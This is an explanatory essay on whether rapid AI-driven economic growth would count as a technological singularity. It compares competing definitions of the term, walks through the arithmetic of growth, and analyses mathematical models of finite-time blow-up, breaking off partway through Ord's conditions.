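# Would Rapid Economic Growth Driven by AI Count as a Technological Singularity?

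## The question and the arithmetic of growth

A "technological singularity" is a turning point in technological progress, but writers disagree about what kind. Some use the term for a large acceleration in economic growth. Others reserve it for growth that would become infinite at a finite date, for a time when people can no longer foresee what comes next, or for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. The choice between these meanings made little practical difference for decades, but it matters more now that companies building artificial intelligence (AI) publish scenarios in which the American economy grows several times faster than it does today.

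On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told finance officials in Bangkok that the singularity had begun (Clark, *Import AI 477*, 2026). He also said that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from a little over $30 trillion now. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* (2026) traces that number to the most extreme of three scenarios by Anthropic's economists. Growth in that scenario reaches about 15% a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) attaches no probability to any of the three.

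Many economists expect far less growth, including some who think very highly of the technology. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but still treat 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and his colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists, experienced forecasters and members of the public. According to the investment newsletter *How fast is AI going to develop?*, even if AI progressed rapidly, only the AI specialists expected growth above 4% a year.

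Clark may not disagree with these economists about the figures. In an earlier interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he predicted growth of 3–5%, not the 20–30% that some enthusiasts expected. A month before the lecture he told NPR, in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), that AI would get very good but would enter the economy more slowly. In a later issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 480*, he defines the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results, a definition that doesn't depend on any growth rate. By contrast, *AI's phony war?*, a newsletter essay on the same dispute, uses growth as its only test and concludes that the roughly 2% in official projections would not amount to a singularity.

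Now suppose that output grows at 4% a year while AI systems prove theorems faster than mathematicians can read them. Clark would call that a singularity and the essayist presumably would not. Suppose instead that output grows at 15% because robots build more and more copies of factories that everybody understands. The two might well swap sides, with no dispute about a single statistic. And a reader who wants growth to become infinite would refuse the name in both cases. (That reader gets no help from the $44 trillion scenario either: Korinek and colleagues note that their model cannot generate a mathematical singularity.)

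The disagreement is partly about the word "singularity" and partly about growth. People get the arithmetic of growth wrong often enough that it needs explaining first.

### Output, growth rate and doubling time

Output is the value of the goods and services produced in a year, adjusted for inflation so that rising prices alone do not count as growth. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product for the world. Neither is as well defined as a count of tonnes or barrels. The economist Phil Trammell even says, in a podcast by the research organisation Epoch AI, that real GDP "is not a quantity", because new goods keep changing what there is to add up. The arithmetic here can still treat it as a number.

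The growth rate is the percentage by which this year's output exceeds last year's. The doubling time is how long output would take to double if that rate held.

| Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Output after 15 years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 135 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 418 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 5,119 |
| 100% | 1 year | 3,276,800 |

The top row matches the past century in the United States, where income per person has doubled about every 35 years. No rich country has sustained the growth rates in the other rows for long, and the last column gives a better feel for them than the first. This is why Moll and Imas advise people to start with levels, by asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time sounds like a lot, and it takes growth of 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, a country would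 be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Even the economists' 4–5% would be a large change, since it would cut the doubling time from 35 years to between 14 and 18.

Growth would also take time to reach its new rate. To double its output in 15 years, a country that grows at only 2% a year for the first five would need to grow at about 6.1% a year for the remaining ten.

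A doubling time assumes that the growth rate lasts. If an economy grows by 15% for one year and then returns to 2%, its output will be about 13% higher than on its old path. That is a large gain, but the economy would double every five years only if it kept growing at 15%. Headlines about growth forecasts can easily omit this condition.

People often estimate doubling times by dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate, but this shortcut becomes inaccurate at the growth rates where talk of a singularity starts. At 2% it correctly gives 35 years. At 30% it gives 2.3 years when the answer is 2.6, and at 100% it gives about eight months when the answer is a year.

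Another source of confusion is that economists often report growth as the change in the logarithm of output, which differs noticeably from the ordinary yearly percentage when growth is fast. Korinek and colleagues use this scale when they give growth of 15.4% for their extreme scenario, which is 16.6% in ordinary terms. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public guide to the same model, gives a doubling time of 4.5 years, which is consistent with that figure. A reader who treats 15.4% as an ordinary yearly rate will instead get 4.8 years. The two scales hardly differ at 2% growth, but at high rates readers need to know which one a figure uses.

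It also matters whose output is growing, because a growth threshold is much harder for the world to pass than for one country. If a country that makes up a quarter of the world economy grows at 15% while the rest of the world grows at 3%, world output grows at 6%. The Anthropic scenarios cover only the United States.

### Constant rates, rising rates and infinity

Growth is exponential in the mathematical sense if its percentage rate stays the same, even at 2% a year, whereas "exponential" in everyday speech means very fast. An economy that starts at 100 and grows by 10% a year goes to 110, then 121, then 133.1. The yearly gains get bigger (10, then 11, then 12.1) and the graph curves upward, which looks like acceleration, but the growth rate stays at 10% and the economy doubles every 7.3 years.

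Super-exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate rises without limit. Suppose the rate is 2% in the first year and rises by two percentage points every year. After ten years output has gone from 100 to 280, where a constant 2% would have brought it to 122. The first doubling takes about eight years and the next less than four. The rate passes 30% after year 15 and 100% after year 50. Output becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

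In the mathematical model of singular growth, output reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and each later one half as long as the one before. These times add up to 20 years, so output doubles infinitely many times before year 20 and exceeds any finite number as that date approaches. This path results from a strong feedback in which the growth rate doubles each time output doubles.

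Shrinking doubling times are not enough by themselves to produce a singularity, though. If the first doubling again takes ten years, the second five, the third a third of ten years, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the times also shrink toward zero. But their sum slowly grows past any limit, so although this path is super-exponential, there is no date at which it becomes infinite. The table compares it with the singular path and a steady exponential one, all starting from 100.

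| Output reaches | Constant rate | Rising rate, never infinite | Infinite at year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | year 10 | year 10 | year 10 |
| 400 | year 20 | year 15 | year 15 |
| 800 | year 30 | year 18.3 | year 17.5 |
| 1,600 | year 40 | year 20.8 | year 18.8 |
| 102,400 | year 100 | year 29.3 | year 19.98 |

In year 15, an economist who knew only the dates of the doublings could tell both accelerating paths from the exponential one but not from each other, even though one would reach infinity five years later and the other never would. Noise in real data would keep the two hard to separate for longer. Evidence that growth is accelerating is therefore weak evidence for a singularity in the strict sense, even when the acceleration is real.

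Faster-than-exponential growth may also be temporary. If the annual growth rate rises from 2% to 15% over five years and then stays at 15%, growth is faster than exponential during those five years and exponential afterwards. Someone who extrapolated the trend from halfway through the rise would wrongly predict that output will become infinite.

The shape of an economy's growth path is also a poor guide to how fast it is growing at any given moment. If the singular path above is smoothed out between its doublings, that economy has grown fourfold by year 15, while an economy that doubles every year has grown more than thirty-thousandfold. The singular economy overtakes the other only about ten minutes before the end of year 20. For nearly all of that time, a definition based on reaching infinity and one based on speed can classify the same two economies in opposite ways.

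Nobody expects a real economy to produce an infinite quantity of anything, so when a model reaches infinity in some year, the sensible reading is that it stops describing the economy before then. Whether that makes the strict definition of a singularity useless or merely demanding is a separate question, which we need the equations to answer.

### Automation, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

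Three further ideas run through the literature, and people often use them as if they were growth figures, which they are not.

Automation means that a machine does a task that a person used to do. In an example from Anthropic's guide, AI that helps a nurse draft discharge instructions augments her work, while AI that charts a patient's vital signs on its own automates part of it. An economy can use its output to build more machines but not more workers, so automating tasks loosens the limit that labour supply places on growth.

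A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all intellectual work. The term describes ability, and a superintelligence that nobody used would add nothing to output.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, so capability rises faster and faster. The phrase comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. The essay *Is This the Singularity?* recounts that he thought machine intelligence would rapidly leave human intelligence behind.

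Any of these can happen without the fast growth that people associate with it. Clerical automation can spread for years while growth stays at 3%. Moll and Imas accept an explosion in capabilities but deny that double-digit growth will soon follow, because AI has to be adopted, people have to keep spending on the things it makes, and some inputs stay scarce. They may be wrong about how long those obstacles will last, but their position is consistent.

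### The order of judgement

Taking the steps in this order can avoid much of the argument over whether a particular period of growth counts as a technological singularity.

1. Fix the definition, before looking at the numbers. The same path can pass one definition and fail another, and a judge who chooses afterwards will tend to choose the one that gives the answer already in mind.
2. Find the shape of the growth path: a constant rate, a rising rate, a climb from one steady rate to another, or a curve that heads for infinity. A single year's growth figure cannot settle this.
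3. Test the path against the definition. For some definitions this means a calculation on output. For Clark's it means asking what people can still understand, and output figures are at best indirect evidence.
4. Check the cause. A country that strikes oil or rebuilds after a war can grow very fast for several years with no new technology whatever, and a *technological* singularity has to come from technology.

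## Choosing the definition to judge by

Choosing a definition is hard because "singularity" has at least nine meanings. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Anders Sandberg, 2009) identifies nine in the literature and notes that many writers use several at once. Only some of the nine involve economic growth. The word's history partly explains why they share a name.

### From an obituary to a theory of superhuman minds

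The earliest known use of the term is in a sentence from an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann about the acceleration of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be bringing history towards "some essential singularity" beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The sentence describes both an acceleration and a limit beyond which life changes in kind, without mentioning thinking machines or economic output. Later writers have tended to adopt either the acceleration or the limit.

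"Essential singularity" is a mathematical term for a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite, and keeps coming close to every possible value however near the point one looks. A function that just goes to infinity has a different kind of singularity, called a pole. Both men knew this, so if they meant the phrase technically, they had wild behaviour in mind more than infinite progress. But the remark is weak evidence, because it comes from a conversation that one man wrote down after the other had died.

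The idea that machines would bring about the change has a different origin. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His definition concerns ability and doesn't mention economic output. The philosopher David Chalmers, who analysed Good's argument in 2010, uses "singularity" for the same explosion.

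Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, joined the two ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that technology would soon create minds greater than human, whether through AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biology. Progress would then become much faster, and people would have to discard their old models of the world. Vinge read von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress, but to Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". By this definition, a society could become immensely rich without a singularity. Vinge described one way this might happen, in which hardware would become very powerful but nothing would ever wake up, and people would probably see the period as a golden age even though progress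 was ending.

Five years later Vinge cut the concept down further. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) spent two weeks debating it on a mailing list for futurists, where the economist Robin Hanson tried to get a definite claim about speed from him. Hanson pointed out that if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its usual pace, the economy might double every two years, growing 41% a year. He wasn't sure that even this was fast enough for what Vinge had described. Vinge replied that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress that people find less understandable than any in the past. Neither claim included a speed, and Vinge allowed for a slow "soft takeoff" as well as a hard one. Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing and speed but did not make them part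 of the concept. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, had already written that human beings might dissolve into a collective mind that no novelist could imagine while an economist observed "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP".

### How growth came into it

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) popularised the word, made speed part of the definition again. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his description of a future period in which technological change is "so rapid, its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed". Both of his conditions, speed and depth, concern technology. Economic output would presumably grow quickly in such a period, but Kurzweil doesn't define the period by that growth.

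Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, an essay from three months before the mailing-list debate, asked what it would take to get explosive economic growth. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he described a singularity as an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, followed by very rapid change. He thought human-level machine intelligence "would do nicely" to produce one, so nothing has to be smarter than a person. Big Think's *The Economics of the Singularity* reports that he counts the agricultural and industrial revolutions as two past singularities. Econlib (2008) quotes a passage in which he says that if a third followed the same pattern, the world economy would double every week to every month. His definition is unusually easy to apply because historians can study records of the earlier cases. It is also very different from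 Vinge's, because neither revolution involved a superhuman mind.

Other economists also define a singularity by growth, but require computing to be the cause. In *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015) uses the term for a boundary that computing and AI might cross, after which growth accelerates sharply as improvements cascade through the economy. His tests suggested that the boundary was not near. The invention of farming could not qualify under this definition, however much it sped up growth, because it did not involve computing.

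James Pethokoukis, a newsletter writer who favours faster growth, defines the singularity in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?* (2026) as growth so rapid that "the intuitions of standard economics begin to crumble". This definition is vivid but hard to use, because he attaches no rate to it and it isn't clear which intuitions he means or whose. Korinek and colleagues reach growth of about 15% inside an economic model, so if their extreme scenario came true, an economist might be astonished by the world but still find that the theory held.

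### The mathematical sense

The oldest meaning of "singularity" is the mathematical one behind the term "singular growth", a date at which some quantity in a model becomes infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the word only in this sense, for AI capability, and remarks that futurists have borrowed it for "various kinds of pivotal moment". The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish two types of growth explosion. Type I is super-exponential growth that stays finite at every date. Type II is singular growth, the only type that is a singularity in the strict sense.

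Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects anything to actually become infinite, and Sandberg writes that few, if any, find infinite progress plausible. He also recounts a discussion between Kurzweil, Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which Kurzweil thought the evidence might justify a growth rate that itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed so unlikely. His singularity, the best known in popular writing, is therefore not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

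### Nine meanings and four criteria

Sandberg's nine meanings fall under four criteria, with two left over.

| Sandberg's meaning | What has to happen | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy with it | Jump in the rate of change |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Jump in the rate of change |
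| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Greater-than-human intelligence |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates minds smarter than ours | Greater-than-human intelligence |
| Prediction horizon | People can't predict the future from what they now know | Loss of predictability |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Jump in the rate of change, if the shift shows up in growth |
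| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings higher payoffs and more instability, until a crisis | None |
| Inflexion point | Change stops speeding up and begins to slow down | None |
| Infinite progress | Progress becomes infinite in finite time | Infinity at a finite date |

The "complexity disaster" definition is a theory of how growth runs into a crisis, so it would need its own tests. The "inflexion point" definition is nearly the reverse of what most people mean by a singularity, since an economy reaches that point when its growth stops accelerating.

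Taken literally, Sandberg's wording of the "accelerating change" definition is too broad, because it includes growth that is merely exponential. The past century of steady 2% growth in the United States would then count as a singularity. The criterion therefore has to be a jump in the growth rate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, drew up a shorter list in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

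The core claim of the Accelerating Change school is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely. The core claim of the Event Horizon school is that minds better than ours will make the future strange in a way that new gadgets never could. Its strong claim is that predicting a smarter mind would take a mind at least as smart as that one, so the future is absolutely unpredictable. The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school is that smarter minds can build smarter minds. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges until it reaches physical limits.

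Yudkowsky's main point was that the three schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. Somebody who extends today's computing trends to 2099 denies both that the future is unpredictable and that smarter machines would speed those trends up. It annoyed him when people mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste". His annoyance is understandable, because a speaker who combines one school's precise dates with another's awe holds a position that no school could defend.

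Adding the mathematical sense to these three schools gives the four criteria:

1. Infinity at a finite date: the model that best fits the growth path has output going to infinity at some date.
2. A jump in the rate of change: growth moves to a rate far above anything in the earlier trend.
3. Loss of predictability: people can no longer make useful forecasts about things they used to forecast.
4. Greater-than-human intelligence as the cause: whatever happens, minds that exceed ours bring it about.

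Superhuman intelligence is a condition on what causes a singularity, so a writer can combine it with any of the other criteria. Vinge combined it with a loss of understanding. Nordhaus combined a jump in growth with a weaker condition on the cause, which ordinary computing would satisfy.

Calum Chace's "economic singularity" fits none of these, despite the name. Chace, a writer on AI, means the moment when a machine can do every paid task more cheaply, better and faster than a person. His definition concerns whether people can earn a living. He expects great wealth to follow, but the definition would still be met if machines undercut human workers by a few per cent and output grew at 3%. Conversely, output could grow very fast while people still earned good money at the few tasks machines could not do. Vinge treated mass technological unemployment as a symptom on the way to the singularity,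 which seems better than making it part of the definition.

### What each writer would make of fast growth

Fast growth is sufficient for a singularity if it would count as one by itself, and necessary if there can be no singularity without it. It is a likely effect if the writer defines the singularity by something else that would probably speed up growth. It is irrelevant if the definition leaves it out and gives no particular reason to expect it.

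| Writer | What has to happen | Fast growth is |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reports him | Human affairs cannot continue as we know them | A likely effect of the same acceleration |
| Good | Machines design ever better machines | A likely effect |
| Vinge, 1993 | Minds greater than human make old models useless | A likely effect, never sufficient |
| Vinge in the debate of Finney and colleagues, 1998 | Superhuman minds bring less understandable progress | Irrelevant |
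| Kurzweil | Technology transforms human life quickly and for good | A likely effect |
| Yudkowsky, on the intelligence explosion | Smarter minds build smarter minds | A likely effect |
| Chalmers | The same | A likely effect |
| Hanson in IEEE Spectrum | Growth departs overwhelmingly from its trend | Necessary and, if the departure is large enough, sufficient |
| Nordhaus | Computing pushes growth past a boundary | Necessary, and sufficient only with that cause |
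| Pethokoukis | Growth defeats standard economic intuition | Necessary, and sufficient at some rate he does not give |
| Aghion, Jones and Jones, Type I | The growth rate rises without limit | Necessary in the end, never sufficient |
| Aghion, Jones and Jones, Type II | Output becomes infinite at a finite date | Necessary in the end, never sufficient |
| Ord | AI capability becomes infinite at a finite date, in the model | Irrelevant |
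| Clark | Science advances faster than people can make sense of it | Irrelevant |

A few entries are judgement calls. Good and Chalmers define their explosion by ability alone, so one could fairly move both to "irrelevant". Moving them would change little, because neither can be read as treating fast growth as sufficient. Only Hanson and Pethokoukis treat fast enough growth as sufficient whatever technology causes it, and neither gives a number for "fast enough". Calling 15% growth a singularity on the growth rate alone therefore means siding with a minority of these writers.

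### Proving one sense and concluding another

Because "singularity" has more than one meaning, an argument can start with one and finish with another. For example, someone might argue that AI will raise growth to 15% a year, that growth like that is a singularity, that nobody can foresee what lies beyond a singularity, and that there is therefore no point in planning pensions for 2045.

Each premise has a respectable defender, but "singularity" is used in Hanson's sense to describe the growth and in Vinge's sense to rule out foresight. The conclusion follows only if the two senses are the same. Economists who project 15% growth can also estimate its effect on incomes and tax revenue in 2045, which is much of what a pension planner wants to know. Their estimates may be wrong, but the growth rate alone is no reason to think forecasting is hopeless.

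Sceptics make a similar mistake. Sandberg complains that the word has led people to assume that a technological singularity involves a mathematical one, which they can then ignore as physically impossible. On this reasoning, output can never be infinite, so there will be no singularity and superhuman machines are nothing to worry about. But Good's argument depends on machines being much better than people at designing machines, not on anything being infinite.

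Suppose Nordhaus's tests are right and no sharp acceleration of growth is close. A newspaper could fairly report that the singularity, as he defines it, is not near. But a reader would be mistaken to infer from this that superintelligence is not near, since AI capabilities can explode without a matching jump in growth, as Moll and Imas argue.

A reader can catch these slips by replacing "singularity" with its definition wherever it occurs and rereading the argument. Usually a premise is missing. Someone who infers fast growth from superhuman machines also has to show that firms will use the machines widely and that scarce inputs won't hold output back. Inferring unpredictability from fast growth requires showing that the things people want to forecast become unstable as well as large. These premises may be true, and a good deal of serious research is about whether they are, but a speaker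 who switches between two senses of the word never has to defend them.

### Measuring a vague word or changing the subject

Economists who define the singularity by growth have a reasonable motive. In the debate of Finney and colleagues, Hanson complained that many people expected a big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, so no single view got enough criticism to improve. Yudkowsky parodied the same problem in mock-biblical prose, with each observer describing the singularity in terms of his own profession. The mathematician sees a breakdown of models, the nanotechnologist sees complete control over matter, and the economist sees a rapid but knowable speed-up like all the others.

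A growth rate at least gives everyone the same measure. Statisticians publish it, and a forecaster who predicts 30% is clearly wrong if the figure turns out to be 3%. Intelligence has no standard unit. Ord notes that researchers who model self-improving AI often avoid the "extremely thorny" problem of measuring intelligence by tracking how efficiently the AI uses its computing power.

The word's history also supports the economists more than their critics suggest. Ulam's sentence is 35 years older than Vinge's essay, and Vinge himself thought that von Neumann had meant normal progress. Yet Yudkowsky's post credits Vinge with coining the word and treats his meaning as the original one. If the first use decided the definition, a singularity would not have to involve superhuman intelligence.

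The objection to using growth as the test is that growth is a different topic. Yudkowsky says the intelligence explosion is not the same thesis as the general economic speed-up that people now often call a singularity. Vinge describes a golden age with riches but no singularity, and in Sullivan's example human beings merge into a collective mind while the growth statistics look ordinary. Judging by growth would misclassify both cases, so it is hard to defend as a rough measure of what Vinge was talking about.

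A growth-based definition is also less precise than it looks, because somebody has to choose the rate at which growth becomes singular, and statistics can't settle that. Hanson could not tell whether 41% would satisfy Vinge. The researcher Tom Davidson draws a line at 30% growth in world output, but he calls growth above that rate "explosive growth", a plain phrase that any economist can use. Calling it a "singularity" instead adds no information about the economy and suggests that the world as we know it is ending. The growth figure may be no evidence at all for that.

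This objection seems right about some uses of growth figures and wrong about others. Hanson said what he meant and drew conclusions about economies, so it would be unfair to accuse him of changing the subject. But someone who asks whether machines have advanced beyond human understanding isn't answered by being told that GDP is growing at 2%, and *AI's phony war?* comes close to giving that reply. Its growth test may be sound, but it doesn't address Clark's claim, because Clark defines the singularity by whether people can keep up with science. Clark adds to the confusion by announcing the singularity and a $44 trillion economy in the same lecture, where a finance official could understandably take the second as evidence for the first.

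### Which one to use

The best definition depends on how the judgment will be used. A finance ministry that wants to know whether its debt projections still hold should look for a jump in the growth rate, and it doesn't need to settle whether the machines responsible are smarter than people. An insurer with thirty-year commitments should focus on whether growth is predictable, because slow growth with wild swings could hurt it more than fast, steady growth. A safety regulator needs to know whether machines are smarter than the people who have to control them, preferably long before those machines affect GDP.

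When a growth model reaches infinity at a finite date, that result is mainly useful to people who build models, as a warning to stop trusting the model some time before that date. Sandberg compares this with theories of gravity. Newton's and Einstein's theories both contain singularities, which mark where the theories stop applying but are no reason to discard them.

Someone checking another person's claim should use that person's definition, even if it is odd. If the claimant never gave a definition, the conclusion they draw is the best clue. If they say that the singularity has begun and that governments must therefore rewrite their budgets, their argument depends on a change in growth. If they also say that humans are about to lose control, that claim depends on superhuman machines, and GDP figures cannot support it.

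A definition also has to be one that some decades could meet and others could fail. Michael Lorrey, another participant in the 1998 debate, thought of the singularity as a horizon that moves away as people become more capable, so nobody ever reaches it. Sullivan suggested it might already have happened, because companies routinely make things too complex for any one mind, such as a Boeing 747. Neither view helps in judging a particular decade, because every recent decade would get the same verdict.

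In his post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky tests a definition by asking whether anything follows from it. He asks what would make the inflexion point, the time when technology is developing fastest, interesting apart from its definition. A growth threshold of 30% would fail the same test if nothing important changed when growth passed it.

A verdict based on growth also has to specify whose output counts, how fast it must grow and how long that growth must last. Sandberg found that writers disagree about whether a singularity is local or global, whether it is a moment or a long process, and whether "fast" refers to a computer's timescale or a historian's. Kurzweil, for example, describes a period, while Vinge describes a point.

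Some people would rather drop the word "singularity". According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, the AI alignment community (researchers who try to make AI systems do what people intend) no longer uses it much, and people have used it inconsistently. Dropping it is probably sensible for most purposes, because "growth has tripled" and "machines now design most new chips" are both more informative than "the singularity has begun". Someone who still has to decide whether the word applies can get most of the same benefit by always attaching a name or a criterion to it, as in "a singularity in Nordhaus's sense".

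## Testing whether output would become infinite at a finite date

Whether a growth path ever reaches infinity depends on how strongly output feeds back into its own growth. The usual equation expresses that feedback with one adjustable number, r:

dA/dt = k · Aʳ

In the equation dA/dt = k · Aʳ, A is the quantity that is growing, dA/dt is how many units it gains per year, and k is a constant that sets the pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k · Aʳ⁻¹. If r is 1, the growth rate stays at k, which is exponential growth. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A gets bigger. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A gets bigger, and mathematicians call the path hyperbolic. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains the same cases in terms of returns. When each gain is harder to achieve than the last, growth fades towards zero, and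 when returns increase, the quantity goes to infinity in finite time.

The date of infinity takes a few lines to derive. Moving everything that involves A to one side gives A⁻ʳ dA = k dt, and adding up both sides from the start (integrating) gives

A₀¹⁻ʳ − A¹⁻ʳ = (r − 1) · k · t

where A₀ is the starting value. If r exceeds 1, then A¹⁻ʳ shrinks to zero as A goes to infinity, so infinity arrives when the right-hand side has grown to A₀¹⁻ʳ. Since k · A₀ʳ⁻¹ is just the growth rate at the start, g₀, the waiting time T comes out as

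T = 1 / ((r − 1) · g₀)

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, derives the same formula for AI that designs its successors.

If an economy grows at 3% now and has r = 2, then T is 1/0.03, or 33.3 years. When r is 2, growth over the past twelve months exactly equals one divided by the number of years left, so growth reaches 30% only in year 30. The table compares this economy with one that grows at a constant 30%.

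| Year | Output with r = 2 | Growth over the past year | Output at a constant 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3% | 100 |
| 10 | 143 | 4.3% | 1,379 |
| 20 | 250 | 7.5% | 19,005 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30% | 262,000 |
| 33 | 10,000 | 300% | 575,600 |

In year 30 both economies are growing at the same rate, but the one on the right, whose growth rate is constant, is 262 times as big as the accelerating one. It still fails the test, and would fail even at 300% a year, because r = 1 makes the denominator zero, so there is no finite date at which its output becomes infinite. The accelerating economy passes, although its growth never exceeds 7.5% a year in the first twenty years.

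The date is very sensitive to r. With the same starting growth rate of 3% a year, output becomes infinite after 17 years if r is 3, 67 years if r is 1.5, and 333 years if r is 1.1.

The formula is easy to misuse because it gives a date for any positive growth rate once someone assumes that r is above 1. If an analyst assumes r = 2, an economy that grows by 3% every year forever will always appear to be 33 years from infinite output. The analyst therefore has to show that the growth rate rises with output. With r = 2, it has to double each time output doubles, and with r = 1.5, it has to double each time output quadruples. Recalculating the date every decade is a good check, because the date stays the same on a hyperbolic path but moves ten years later each time on an exponential path.

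*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses r for a ratio, the returns to extra research labour divided by the speed at which ideas get harder to find. This ratio also has a threshold of 1, but it isn't the exponent on A, so putting it into the formula above will generally give the wrong date.

### Acceleration that never reaches infinity

Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* lists the ways AI could change growth, ranging from a fall in the growth rate, through a lasting rise, to the two types of growth explosion described by Aghion, Jones and Jones. The equation above can't produce Type I, in which output stays finite at every date. As r rises past 1, the path changes directly from exponential growth to Type II, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. Anyone who fits this equation to data that show accelerating growth has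 therefore already assumed a singularity.

Ord makes this criticism in his paper of August 2026, and gets round the problem by replacing Aʳ with an unspecified function:

dA/dt = f(A)

Since f(A) is the speed of growth at height A, a small climb takes the height of the climb divided by the speed. Adding up the times for all the small climbs from A₀ to infinity gives the date:

T = ∫ dA / f(A)

If that total is finite, the path is singular. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. (It also requires that f(A) never drops to zero on the way, because then the climb would stop.)

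The function A log A just fails this test. The growth rate rises with the logarithm of output, or roughly with its number of digits. Suppose growth is one percentage point for each zero in output, so 3% when output is a thousand and 6% when it is a million. The number of zeros then doubles about every 160 years, so output takes that long to go from a thousand to a million and as long again to reach a trillion. Growth passes 30% after about 530 years and continues to rise without limit, but output never becomes infinite. With r = 2, growth would instead have risen from 3% to 3,000% as output went from a thousand to a million.

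The gap between exponential and singular growth is very narrow in this setting. If A grows at a rate of A log A, it outpaces an exponential but stays finite at every date, whereas a rate of A(log A)² makes it infinite at a finite date. Ord suggests that AI research could fall in this gap if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes more useful in proportion to the logarithm of A. But he admits that almost any drag on research would move it out of the gap, and that the case would matter little if not for what happens when feedback takes time.

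### Why the feedback loop has to keep speeding up

In the equations so far, each increase in capability immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, though, developers must design and train a model before they can use it to develop its successor. Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the generation time.

If A starts at 1 and each year-long loop adds A² to it, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after the fifth loop, more than three million. A grows far faster than exponentially but stays finite at every date. If the same rule runs continuously, as dA/dt = A², A becomes infinite at the end of the first year, when the stepped version has only reached 2.

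The stepped version never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of loops fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. This is true however much each loop adds, and even if the loops get shorter, as long as they never get shorter than some minimum, say a week or a second.

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a continuous equation in which the pace of research depends on the AI systems of some time earlier. With their illustrative values, capability would become infinite after about 17 months if improvements took effect immediately, but it stays finite at every date with any fixed delay. Growth can still be enormous, since with a three-month delay the logarithm of capability doubles about every six months. Their proof covers a model in which all the AI researchers' labour is subject to the delay, so an additional channel that worked instantly could make capability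 infinite at a finite date again.

The remaining possibility is that the loops themselves get shorter. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and after four years they have been through infinitely many doublings. Ord's Singularity Theorem generalises this. A quantity that grows through such a loop becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

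1. The times taken by successive loops add up to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about doing infinitely many things in a finite time.
2. The amounts that successive loops add to A sum to infinity. This is the boundlessness condition.

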